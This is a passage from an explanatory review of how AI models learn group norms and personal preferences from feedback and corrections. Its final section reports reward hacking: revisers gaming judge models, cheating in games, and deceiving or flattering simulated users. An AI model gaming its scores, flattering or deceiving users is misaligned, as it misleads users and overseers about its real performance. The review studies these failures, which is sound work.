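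In one of their tests, the system had to choose repeatedly among five options, one of which paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Even with the sampling model's temperature at 1, the system often favoured the option that had paid out most so far. Raising the temperature further made its choices more like true posterior sampling. If a model explicitly told to sample tends to return its best guess at a temperature of 1, a reviser at a temperature of 0 is unlikely to be sampling.

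If the reading were correct, theory would give a developer some assurance that the reviser would explore sensibly and correct itself over time. Without that assurance, the developer has to measure how often the policies are right, as with any other reviser.

### One assistant for a divided group

The mixed groups raise a question that would remain even if the reviser were perfect. Let p be the share of selfish members and q the probability that the assistant ends up with a selfish policy. If the assistant serves a member chosen at random, the probability that its policy agrees with that member's is

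A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.8, a policy drawn in the same proportions as the group has q = 0.8 and agrees with a random member 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. An assistant that always follows the majority has q = 1 and agrees 80 per cent of the time. An assistant that can tell which kind of person it is dealing with could agree 100 per cent of the time.

| How the assistant gets its policy | Agreement with selfish members | Agreement with altruistic members | Agreement with a random member |
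|---|---|---|---|
| Draw in proportion to the group | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Always follow the majority | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Identify the person first, without error | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Matching the group's proportions is therefore a poor way to agree with its members. Average agreement is linear in q with slope 2p − 1, so whenever one norm has a majority, agreement keeps rising until q = 1. In an evenly divided group the slope is zero, and every value of q gives 50 per cent agreement.

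The figures for proportional draws are also averages over many simulations, but a developer would deploy the assistant from only one. In four cases out of five, that assistant would be selfish with everyone and agree with 80 per cent of the members. In the fifth, it would be altruistic with everyone and agree with 20 per cent. An altruistic member would therefore see the assistant behave altruistically either always or never, rather than a fifth of the time.

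Averaging the offers would also hide this. In the 80/20 group, the users' mean offer is 20 per cent. The mean across assistants is also 20 per cent when 80 per cent of them offer nothing and the rest offer everything. An assistant that always offered 20 per cent would have the same mean, though nobody in the group behaves that way.

Which assistant counts as aligned with a group depends on whether the group has to make a single choice. A club that sends one newsletter must choose one style, and following the majority is reasonable, at least if the minority doesn't care much more strongly. A lottery weighted by the size of each side is also defensible, since it gives the minority a chance. But people usually expect to agree to a lottery before it decides anything for them, and here the outcome would depend on incidental details, such as which currency a simulation used.

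Most of what an assistant does affects one person at a time. If eight of ten people in an office like short emails and two like long ones, the assistant can write differently for each person if it can tell which type they are. Following the majority would give an average agreement of 0.8. If the assistant instead identifies each person's type correctly with probability r, whatever the type, its average agreement is r, so identifying people works better when r exceeds 0.8. Below that level, the minority still gains, but average agreement across the group is lower than if the assistant had followed the majority.

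Fränken and colleagues suggest having the reviser learn several policies within one run. This would record both norms, but the assistant would still need evidence from each user about which norm they hold, as in "Learning one person's preferences from corrections".

### A group that was easy to read

Learning is fast in the one-norm groups largely because the simulated users all behave alike at a temperature of 0, so eight games between them are nearly identical. If the only candidate norms are selfish, altruistic and fair, and each always produces the same share, a single offer is enough to identify the norm. Fränken and colleagues chose this setting to keep noise out of the first experiments and planned to study variation later.

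People's offers are harder to interpret. A proposer who offers 40 per cent may believe in sharing, or may want as much money as possible and worry that the responder will reject a lower offer. To tell these two norms apart, the reviser would need other evidence, such as what the proposer does when the responder cannot refuse. The instruction to push the policy to the extreme suits users who offer nothing or everything, but it could move the assistant away from the norm of a group that offers 40 per cent.

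GPT-4 also played every part. The users turned the word "altruistic" into an offer of 100 per cent, the reviser described that offer in words, and the assistant turned the words back into an offer. This works only if all three understand the words in the same way, which copies of one model are likely to do but different models might not. In *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), some models played roughly as a purely self-interested player would, others played like people, and some offered more than half. A policy such as "prioritise the well-being of others" might lead one model to offer everything and another to offer 60 per cent. Prompts that GEPA developed for one model did help a different one, so transfer is possible, but nobody has shown it for these policies.

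Fränken and colleagues recorded whether users and assistants accepted offers, but reported only the offers that they made. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues found that giving models different personalities in a prompt changed their offers but not their responses to offers. So an assistant could match a group's generosity while accepting deals that the group would refuse.

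When one model plays both roles, its responses are hard to test because its own offers determine which decisions the responders face. Bin Tareaf instead showed responders a fixed schedule of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. In one version, a responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so it would earn more by rejecting anything lower. Only one of twelve open-weight models set its threshold where the payoffs required, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. This version also checks whether a model is reasoning about the game it is given or repeating training material about a famous experiment. Social Contract AI has no comparable check, and GPT-4's training data presumably includes a good deal about selfish, fair and altruistic play in the ultimatum game.

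A more basic difficulty is that the users never criticise the assistant. The reviser learns mostly from how users treat each other, and the closest they come to giving the assistant feedback is accepting or rejecting its offer. This makes the method closer to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do, than to learning from complaints. The results show that a reviser can turn observed behaviour into a working instruction, but they give little indication of how well the same reviser would handle a remark like "I'd never send anything that long."

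Copying a group's behavior also assumes that people want an assistant to behave as they do. An assistant that copies a selfish group offers nothing to the user it is dealing with, who belongs to that group. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied a related case in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. They asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how appropriate 11 ways of dividing £10 were in the dictator game, where the recipient has to take whatever the other player gives. Some rated divisions made by a person, and the rest rated divisions made by a language model on a person's behalf. Both groups rated the even split most appropriate, but eight of the 11 divisions got lower ratings when the model made them.

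In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, they found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's. The difference was clear only for offers of more than half, so resentment of low offers from a machine can't alone explain it. Both experiments measured opinions about hypothetical divisions, but they suggest that a norm inferred from how people treat one another may differ from the one they would set for an assistant.

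### Hidden norms in group chats

No one seems to have directly replicated Social Contract AI with newer models or with human players. Two benchmarks from 2026 test a related skill, whether a model can pick up an unstated norm from a group chat. The model has to adapt within the conversation, and no reviser writes the norm down for later.

In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) gave eight models the transcript of a chat whose members follow a hidden norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". Each model then wrote the next message. With an ordinary prompt, the models followed the norm in 33.2 per cent of 38 scenarios on average. The score is low partly because the researchers had removed scenarios in which a model complied without seeing any examples.

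They then added a hint that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm. The average rose to 46.1 per cent, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5 went from 47.4 to 81.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.8 to 84.2, while GPT-5.5 barely changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, although a second judge gave similar results. A more explicit prompt to find similar earlier messages and imitate the response could bring scores close to the maximum.

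The reviser in Social Contract AI was explicitly told to look for a principle, so its quick success doesn't show that GPT-4 would have noticed the norm unaided. This is a small objection, since looking for norms is a reviser's job and a developer can always include that instruction. The greater risk is that a reviser told to find a principle will find one where none exists. The evenly divided groups had no shared norm, and the prompt even allowed for disagreement between users, yet about half the runs produced a selfish policy and about half an altruistic one.

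The other benchmark, *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), comes closer to verbal feedback because its simulated groups react when the model breaks the norm. Gemini 3 Flash played the groups and six models were tested, so one model did not fill every role. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, changed its tone or otherwise backed down after 84.3 per cent of the group's reprimands, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did so after 57.6 per cent. Across the models, the rate was 80.4 per cent for direct reprimands and 61.4 per cent for mocking imitation. Like the reviser faced with rude altruists, the models had more trouble when the wording conflicted with the message.

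Backing down once is easier than learning the norm, so Jacniacki and Bilski also checked whether a model that had seen more examples of the norm before its first mistake made fewer mistakes afterwards. This was true of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with modest correlations of −0.33 and −0.24, but the four open-weight models showed no clear effect.

The models' existing habits also reduced compliance. Averaged over the models, compliance was 99.3 per cent when the group used informal address and 64.3 per cent when it used formal address. GPT-4's tendency to split evenly did no lasting harm in the ultimatum game, where the policy stated the norm explicitly, but a default like this could matter more when there is little evidence of the norm. Each chat in these benchmarks tests one norm, and Jacniacki and Bilski note that real groups have many, some of which conflict or apply only to particular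 members.

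## Learning one person's preferences from corrections

A reviser can write down a group's norm once for all its members, but it has to learn personal preferences separately for each user, usually from far fewer conversations. The most natural evidence is the corrections users already make. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) introduced MemPrompt, the forerunner of the methods below. GPT-3 wrote out its understanding of each question along with its answer, and the user could correct that understanding in words. The system stored the correction and added it to the input when a similar question came up. Later systems mostly keep this design but try to infer a general preference from the correction before storing it.

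### From edits to notes

People often fix a draft themselves instead of explaining what is wrong with it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use these edits as feedback. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives the edits and that a description in words can capture it. Their method, CIPHER, tries to recover the description. In round t, the user supplies a context x_t, such as notes for an email, and CIPHER works as follows:

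1. The software finds the k earlier contexts most similar to x_t and retrieves the note stored with each. If k is more than one, a model condenses the notes into a short phrase, f_t.
2. The assistant writes a draft, y_t, with f_t in its instructions.
3. The user edits the draft into y′_t.
4. If the edits are very small, the software stores f_t again with the new context. Otherwise a model compares the two versions, states in a short phrase the preference that best explains the edits, and the software stores that phrase.

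The aim is to save the user work, so the cost is the total amount of editing over T rounds:

C = Σ_t Δ(y_t, y′_t)

Here Δ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If each word is a token, changing "The meeting is now on Thursday" to "We meet Thursday" takes five edits: three deletions and two replacements. The measure is easy to compute but only roughly tracks effort. Deleting two unwanted paragraphs might count as 150 edits and take a second, while correcting a wrong time counts as one or two and may require checking the calendar.

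GPT-4 played the user in two stages. It first decided whether the draft satisfied the hidden preference, and edited the draft only if it did not. Without the first stage, it edited every draft, even those that were already fine. The preference depended on the kind of document, which the assistant was never told. For example, the user wanted emails to friends about a personal problem to be "informal, conversational, short, no closing", and reports to superiors to be structured and respectful. The assistant summarised five kinds of document and wrote four kinds of email, with 200 rounds for each task. It was also GPT-4, with fixed weights. The table gives the average total cost over three runs.

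| How the assistant used earlier edits | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, inferred from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, inferred from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits placed in the input | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, with an instruction to state the preference first | 40,747 | 24,292 |
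| CIPHER, with five retrieved notes | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference placed in the input | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the average editing per email from about 156 tokens to 50. With a different model to judge similarity, total editing across the emails fell further, to 8,391 tokens, 73 per cent less than with no learning. The best reduction for summaries was about 32 per cent. CIPHER also took much less computation to run than putting old edits in the input, because its notes are short.

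For summaries, using a single description of the user's preferences for every document was worse than learning nothing. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, but applying that preference to a story for young children would make the story harder to fix.

The email result is impressive but hard to explain. CIPHER depends on finding notes from similar situations. For summaries, 66 to 82 per cent of the retrieved notes came from the right kind of document, but for emails only 25 to 27 per cent did, about what random selection from four kinds would give. Yet the phrase the assistant used was closest to the correct preference in 36 to 49 per cent of rounds, more than random retrieval would seem to allow. A general phrase that suited several kinds of email would reduce editing, but the methods with a single description reduced it far less than CIPHER did. The reduction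 in editing is therefore not good evidence that CIPHER had learned which preference went with which email.

### Replaying what the user did

CIPHER stores many small notes. PersonaAgent instead maintains one description of each user, the "persona", which serves as that user's standing instructions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaAgent*, start it from a summary of the person's history and then revise it:

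1. The software takes the user's latest n interactions, each with a request q and the user's actual response r.
2. The assistant answers each request again with the current persona, P, producing a simulated response r̂.
3. A model compares r̂ with r and writes feedback on how to change the persona.
4. A model combines the feedback and rewrites P.

In symbols, the method looks for the persona with the smallest total mismatch,

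P* = argmin_P Σ_j L(r̂_j, r_j | q_j)

where L is a written criticism, as in TextGrad, and not a number. In the main experiments, n was three and the model rewrote the persona once. The work happens between sessions, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. No model plays the user in this method. The software replays real requests, and what it simulates is the assistant's side.

The data came from the 100 people with the longest histories in LaMP, a collection of records from real users. The tasks were to predict which of two papers a researcher had cited, which tag a person would give a film, how an author would categorise a news article, and how many stars a reviewer had given a product. The first three scores below are percentages of correct predictions, and the last is the average error in stars.

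| Task | Best other method | PersonaAgent without replay | PersonaAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 86.2 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| Film tags | 47.0 | 48.7 | 51.3 |
| News categories | 76.8 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Product ratings (error) | 0.277 | 0.259 | 0.241 |

Replay improved every score, by two to three points on the first three tasks. These are modest gains from a single run, but the targets were real people's choices. PersonaAgent also did best at writing headlines and paper titles in the style of particular authors.

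A reviser can easily mistake a feature of the task for a feature of the person. For example, the published personas describe all three sample users from the film task as preferring concise answers without unnecessary explanation. The users' records contain only film descriptions and chosen tags, which give no evidence of preferred answer length. The preference more likely came from the initial persona, which included instructions to be concise and leave out explanations. If such a system later wrote emails for these people, it would keep the emails short without evidence that they wanted this.

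### Asking first and correcting afterwards

CIPHER and PersonaAgent wait for the user to reveal a preference. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can also ask. The assistant keeps short written notes for each user, separate from everyone else's, and searches them when a request arrives. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks one question and stores the answer before acting. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it. A model decides whether the correction contains anything worth keeping and, if so, summarises it. If an existing note is similar enough, a model merges the summary into that note. Otherwise the software adds a new one.

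In the researchers' illustration, Kate says on the first day that her favourite drink is Coke. On the second day she is sleepy, and the assistant brings her Coke because its note has no exceptions. She replies, "I prefer tea when I am sleepy", and the assistant adds that condition to its note. On the third day it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee and has to correct it again.

Questions alone can't deal with the third day, because an assistant with a clear note has no reason to ask. Liang and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose the right choice switches once from one option to another, at a random point among T requests, and nothing in the requests reveals the switch. At request t, the switch has already happened with probability t/T, so the old option is wrong with probability t/T and the new one with probability 1 − t/T. An assistant that always picks the option more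 likely to be right will still make about T/4 mistakes on average, which is 50 in 200 requests. An assistant that updates its notes after the first error makes at most one.

With questions and corrections together, the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

K + γ · T · m^(−k)

where K is the number of times the preference changes, γ is the share of ambiguous requests, and the assistant asks k questions about each of these, with m possible answers to each question. The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that every correction reveals the right choice. People who give vague or mistaken corrections would cause more errors, and the system has no special way to detect them.

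The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users who asked a household robot to fetch or put away objects, and 20 who wanted help choosing products. After a learning phase, they tested the assistant on new requests without feedback. They then changed every user's preferences, let the assistant learn again from the old requests, and tested it a second time. The table gives the percentage of requests it handled correctly.

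| Assistant | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household test, the assistant that could only ask questions ended up worse than one with no memory, because it kept relying on its old notes. It recovered better in the shopping test, where all three assistants with memory scored higher after the change than before it, perhaps because they had practiced more by then. Corrections produced most of the improvement in both tests. Adding questions made no clear difference to the household score after the change, but it spared users many of the mistakes an assistant would otherwise make while learning.

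The changes were drastic. The new household preferences reversed the reasoning behind the old ones, so someone who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. The researchers reshuffled the shopping preferences at random. Replacing an old note works well after a complete reversal. It works less well if the user makes an exception for one day, because the system may overwrite a note that will be right again tomorrow. CIPHER has the opposite weakness because it never deletes a note. After a real change, the old notes would still be among the five most similar and could outweigh the new one for several rounds. Gao and colleagues mention that preferences can change over time, but kept them fixed in their experiments.

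### Three corrections to an email

The email user wants short emails to colleagues and detailed ones to friends. Suppose a system keeps notes about this user, and a model updates the notes after each correction.

| Correction | What happens | Notes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She cuts an email to her colleague Sam from four paragraphs to two sentences. | "Emails to Sam: two sentences." |
| 2 | She cuts an email to Priya, another colleague, from three paragraphs to two sentences. | "Always be brief." |
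| 3 | The assistant writes three sentences to her friend Mia about a holiday. She objects: "Mia will want to hear about the whole trip." | "Emails to colleagues: two or three sentences. Emails to friends: full detail." |

The wrong rule, "Always be brief", appears after the second correction and fits everything the reviser has seen. The first correction eliminates two of the four possible rules for her emails, but the second eliminates none because Priya is also a colleague. "Always be brief" has the same support as the true rule, and seems better supported only because two corrections in a row fit it.

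The third correction supplies the missing information, but the reviser can still write the wrong rule. If it treats the correction as a change of mind, it may write "Write detailed emails", and Sam will get four paragraphs again. If it is given only the old note and the new complaint, it can write "Be brief, except to friends". This handles Sam and Mia correctly but also makes the assistant brief with her landlord, about whom she has said nothing. To write the narrower rule in the table, the reviser needs a record that the first two emails went to colleagues, which "Always be brief" omits. The original contexts and corrections are therefore worth keeping even after a model has summarised them.

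The three methods would probably handle the third correction differently. CIPHER would store a new note with Mia's email and leave the others unchanged. The next email to a friend might retrieve that note along with four favouring brevity, and CIPHER prompts the model for the preferences "most represented" among them. PersonaAgent would replay all three emails together, so the reviser could compare them, but Mia's email would drop out of the batch after three more emails to colleagues. The system of Liang and colleagues would probably merge the complaint into the old note. It could have prevented the mistake by asking about friends before writing to Mia, but it asks only when it finds no relevant note, and "Always be brief" looks relevant to everything.

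### Corrections applied where they don't belong

Even when a reviser records a correction accurately, with its limits, the assistant may apply it too widely. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this fault in *RLVF*, using feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They wrote 50 pieces of feedback and had GPT-4 write another 50, each meant to apply only in some situations. For example, one asked for code without explanations in answer to specific Python questions. They tested whether this feedback also affected answers to questions about the Haitian revolution, which are clearly unrelated, and questions about C++ libraries, which look similar but aren't covered.

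The simplest baseline put the feedback in the input and told the model to apply it only where relevant. Another baseline also told the model to reason step by step about whether the feedback applied. Simple rules or GPT-4 compared each answer with the model's answer without the feedback. In the table, higher scores are better for relevant requests, where the model should follow the feedback more closely than before, and lower scores are better for other requests, where its behaviour should stay the same.

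| Method | Effect on relevant requests | Effect on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the input | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the input, with reasoning | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Trained on examples | 0.563 | 0.150 |

With feedback in the input, the unwanted effect was about three quarters the size of the intended one, even though the model had explicit instructions to be selective. Reasoning halved the unwanted effect but also greatly reduced the intended one. The two prompts were nearly tied, at 0.587 and 0.578, on an overall score that weighted the two goals equally.

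The highest-scoring method (0.707 overall) trains the model's weights. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies and similar ones to which it doesn't, and the researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection. The model revises its own answers to the requests to which the feedback applies. Training then teaches it to prefer the revised answers for those requests and to keep its original answers for all others. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) also train added weights, using critiques and the replies of simulated students.

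Stephan and colleagues tested only Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, so the problem may be larger or smaller in a strong current model. Their idea of using similar requests that the feedback doesn't cover would also be useful without training. Before saving a note, a developer could generate a few such requests and check that the note doesn't change the answers. This works when the feedback states its scope, as all the feedback in the study did. It would not have found the problem with "Always be brief", because that note applies to every request.

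### Preferences that fit in a phrase

The simulated users in these studies may also make the problem easier than it would be with real users. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hidden preference as a short list, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", and had it edit drafts to match. CIPHER then asked GPT-4 to explain the edits "in a short phrase" and to name only preferences that are widely used. The experiment therefore favored CIPHER, because the hidden preferences were the kind of common stylistic phrases it was designed to recover. As in Social Contract AI, the same model both simulated the user and inferred the preferences, which makes it more likely that the words were interpreted the same way in both roles.

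In the last row of the CIPHER table, where the assistant received the true phrase, editing fell by 86 per cent for summaries and 94 per cent for emails. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that their test is well designed, and it does confirm that learning the preference would help. But the phrase had produced the edits, so it was bound to explain most of them. We don't know how much of a real person's editing a short phrase could prevent. Someone may cut a sentence because the recipient already knows about the delay, or because it sounds like something her old manager would write. If a phrase could prevent only 40 per cent of her edits, even a perfect version of CIPHER would leave the rest. Putting her past edits in the input might then compare more favourably with CIPHER, since they contain details that a summary leaves out.

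Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER's summaries with people recruited through their personal network. Seven people compared 15 pairs of texts, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's text to that of the method that shows past edits. Three people, who may have been among the seven, edited 20 summaries by CIPHER and by the assistant that knew the true preference. They left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7 per cent of the other assistant's. However, the researchers told everyone which preference to assume, using the same short phrases. The test therefore supports GPT-4's judgement of whether a text fits a phrase, but it can't show whether such a phrase accurately describes a person's own preferences.

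Liang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by giving their users unusual preferences that an assistant could not guess from common sense, and by making many of those preferences depend on the situation. The preferences were still written rules, and the corrections suited a system that stores written notes. In the shopping test, a program told the assistant exactly which feature of the product was wrong. All of these users were simulated. Stephan and colleagues used only written feedback and automatic scoring, without any users.

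Replacing written corrections with choices doesn't necessarily remove the circularity. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) uses a user's choices between pairs of answers to search a fixed pool of written personas, so it can do well only if the pool already contains a suitable persona.

PersonaAgent comes closest to avoiding this problem, because the LaMP benchmark uses data from real people, and nobody wrote hidden preferences for them. PersonaAgent's persona is a written description of a person, but the researchers scored the system on what those people had actually cited, tagged or rated. They did not test it with live users, and nobody in the data was reacting to an assistant. A reviewer's star ratings show what she thinks of products, but not whether she would send an email that PersonaAgent wrote for her.

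## What happens when the critic rewards the wrong thing

The methods described so far keep or build on a revision because it scored well on an edit count, a checklist or a judge model's rating, or because a simulated user stopped complaining. Any of these measures can improve while the emails get no better. This is over-optimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking. They have mostly studied it in models trained by reinforcement learning, but it can also affect an assistant whose weights never change.

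### Revising text is optimisation too

Let Q(s) be the average quality of the assistant's answers under instructions s, as the user would judge them. The loop can't observe Q. It observes a score,

Ĵ(s) = Q(s) + B(s) + ε

where B(s) is the judge's consistent error, such as extra marks for long answers, and ε is luck in the choice of tasks and in the runs. A loop that tries several versions of s and keeps the one with the highest Ĵ can't tell which of the three terms it has raised. Fixing W limits the answers that new text can bring about, but some of those answers will still please the judge more than they should.

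Luck alone can be quite misleading. Suppose a reviser writes ten versions of the instructions that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and a judge passes or fails each version on 24 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) ≈ 0.102

or about 10 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner looks about 1.54 × 10.2 ≈ 16 points better than it is. The developer sees a success rate of 66 per cent, which falls back to 50 per cent on new tasks. The inflation is smaller if all ten versions fail on the same hard tasks, because their scores then rise and fall together. In the multi-seed test of GEPA, which also picked its winner on 24 questions, the average gain was 0.11 larger on those questions than on new topics.

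Real candidates usually differ in quality. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is about

5² / (5² + 10.2²) ≈ 0.19

or a fifth. Using 96 tasks instead of 24 would halve the standard error, but it would do nothing about B(s). A larger test can even make the search better at finding the judge's mistakes, because luck no longer hides a small undeserved bonus.

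### Where a judge's mistake can lead

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to raise a score: changing the weights, picking the best of several answers, and revising the prompt. In an example small enough to calculate exactly, an imaginary assistant has five possible answers, and two imaginary judges make different mistakes about them.

| Answer | How often the assistant gives it | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
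|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates two answers that the assistant rarely gives. Suppose the software draws n answers and returns the one that judge A likes best. Let F_i be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than answer i. The software returns answer i with probability

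F_i^n − F_(i−1)^n

where F_(i−1) is the same probability for the answer ranked just below it. This formula gives the following averages.

| Answers drawn | Judge A's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A moderate search more than doubles the quality. With 100 draws, the quality is slightly lower than with no search, even though the judge's score is still rising.

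Wahi represents a revised prompt as a limited shift of probability in one direction. With judge A, the shift ends at a true quality of 0.60, so the limit helps. With judge B, which overrates the worthless answer that the assistant already gives half the time, the same shift cuts true quality from 0.31 to 0.04 while raising the judge's score from 0.75 to 0.87. The example used no language model, and real prompts may not behave like this. But it shows that small edits aren't automatically safe. If the judge overrates something the assistant already does often, one short instruction may make the assistant do it nearly every time.

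### Essays that pleased their own judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, one copy of the model judged the essay, giving comments and marks out of ten, and another used this feedback to revise it. Both copies used a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style.

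The researchers used two outside measures to check whether the marks reflected the quality of the essays. Another copy of the judge scored each version without seeing the earlier ones. Three people also marked each version, drawn from a group of 23 hired readers with a background in the humanities, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

The judge in the loop and the human markers gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human marks fell while the judge's stayed high. Marks from the outside copy of the judge stayed close to the human ones, so the problem wasn't simply that a model was doing the marking. Pan and colleagues plot the gap but don't give its size as a number. A published example suggests what the judge was rewarding. Over two revisions, the writer made a howling wind howl "relentlessly", made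 the rain "torrential" and added a closing moral about leadership. The judge's mark for detail rose from 5 to 8 to 9, then dropped to 7 when the writer handed in the same text again.

The gap also depended on whether the writer and the judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds. The researchers showed each of them either one or three. When the numbers matched, the judge's marks clearly drifted away from the human ones, more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but there were only 23 essays for each combination, so a smaller gap could have gone unnoticed. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge and the people agreed well throughout only on grammar and punctuation.

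GPT-4 inflated its marks too, but the human markers also thought its later essays were better. *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking* (2024), a companion paper by Alexander Pan (a different Pan) and colleagues, describes another kind of fault, in which a model kept revising tweets to get more engagement from simulated people and the tweets became more toxic. A judge can cause this even if it measures engagement perfectly, because the score leaves toxicity out.

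### The same tests on newer models

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the essay experiment used models from 2023. The closest recent counterpart, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), pairs a writer with a grader for three rounds and then has seven models grade the final projects. The average score from the graders in the loop rose from 89 to 93 per cent for GPT-6 Sol's projects, and all seven graders together gave the final versions 92 per cent. For the weaker GPT-6 Luna, the score in the loop rose from 75 to 88 per cent, and all seven gave 86 per cent. The final scores in the loop were therefore only a point or two too high. Part of the rise came from rules that give a faulty project zero overall, and the outside graders were also models, which might share the same blind spots. A data science project also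 offers more to check than a personal essay.

Newer models still have trouble with feedback that is plainly wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected results of two test cases in each of 184 programming problems. After every attempt, the software showed the model one test that its program had failed. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revision than before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse from round to round, although it kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest test and then change it back when a correct one appeared.

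The models rarely just wrote the false answer into the program. More often, they decided they had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one. Similarly, if a simulated user drifts out of role and praises a four-paragraph email, a reviser could wrongly conclude that she likes long emails after all. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment shows that models are vulnerable to bad feedback, but not how often they receive it.

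Notes kept between conversations may make things worse. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games that they could win by cheating. A model that kept its memory between games tended to cheat again after cheating once. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but didn't stop it.

### What went wrong in a working system

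*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. In one loop, a judge compared the assistant's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain key terms. The reviser detected this pattern and instructed the assistant to begin every explanation with standard text full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the assistant was no more precise at finding defects.

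In another case, a data error had marked some faulty contracts as acceptable. The assistant correctly pointed out that they lacked required tax clauses, but the judge counted this as a mistake. The reviser then deleted the tax rules from the instructions. A wrong label would normally make one score wrong, but here it damaged the assistant's work on every later contract of that kind.

A judge's instructions can also overfit the examples used to tune them. Wahi adjusted a judge of code quality until it gave exactly the same score as human engineers on 80 per cent of 15 repositories. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9 per cent. However, only 15 of the 54 had human scores, and a model calibrated to those scores had labelled the other 39. If the tuning set was the 15 with human scores, as seems likely from the figures, the judge matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39. The drop therefore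 reflects both overfitting and a change in who did the labelling.

The judge also made more basic mistakes. It gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as "defensive". A reviser working from that judge's feedback would have no reason to fix either fault.

### How an assistant could learn to flatter

The same mechanism could teach the assistant to flatter. Suppose the simulated email user rates each conversation, and a compliment raises her rating even though the email is no better. In one episode the assistant praises her sense of tone. The reviser looks for what worked and writes "Acknowledge the user's good judgement before showing the draft." If the compliment adds β to the score but lowers the real quality by δ, because she has to read past it, the net change in score is β − δ. The loop keeps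 the instruction whenever β is larger than δ, even though the conversation is slightly worse. Later revisions could go further and have the assistant tell her that a tactless email to Sam is fine. If the instructions are shared, the assistant flatters everyone, including people who dislike it.

The best-known experiment on optimising for user approval changed the model's weights. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to raise the ratings that simulated users gave a model. The model learned to manipulate or deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to target them and behaved properly with the rest. This supports the first half of the argument, that approval from simulated users can reward the wrong behaviour. It doesn't show that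 a reviser limited to text would find such a selective strategy, which it would have to write down.

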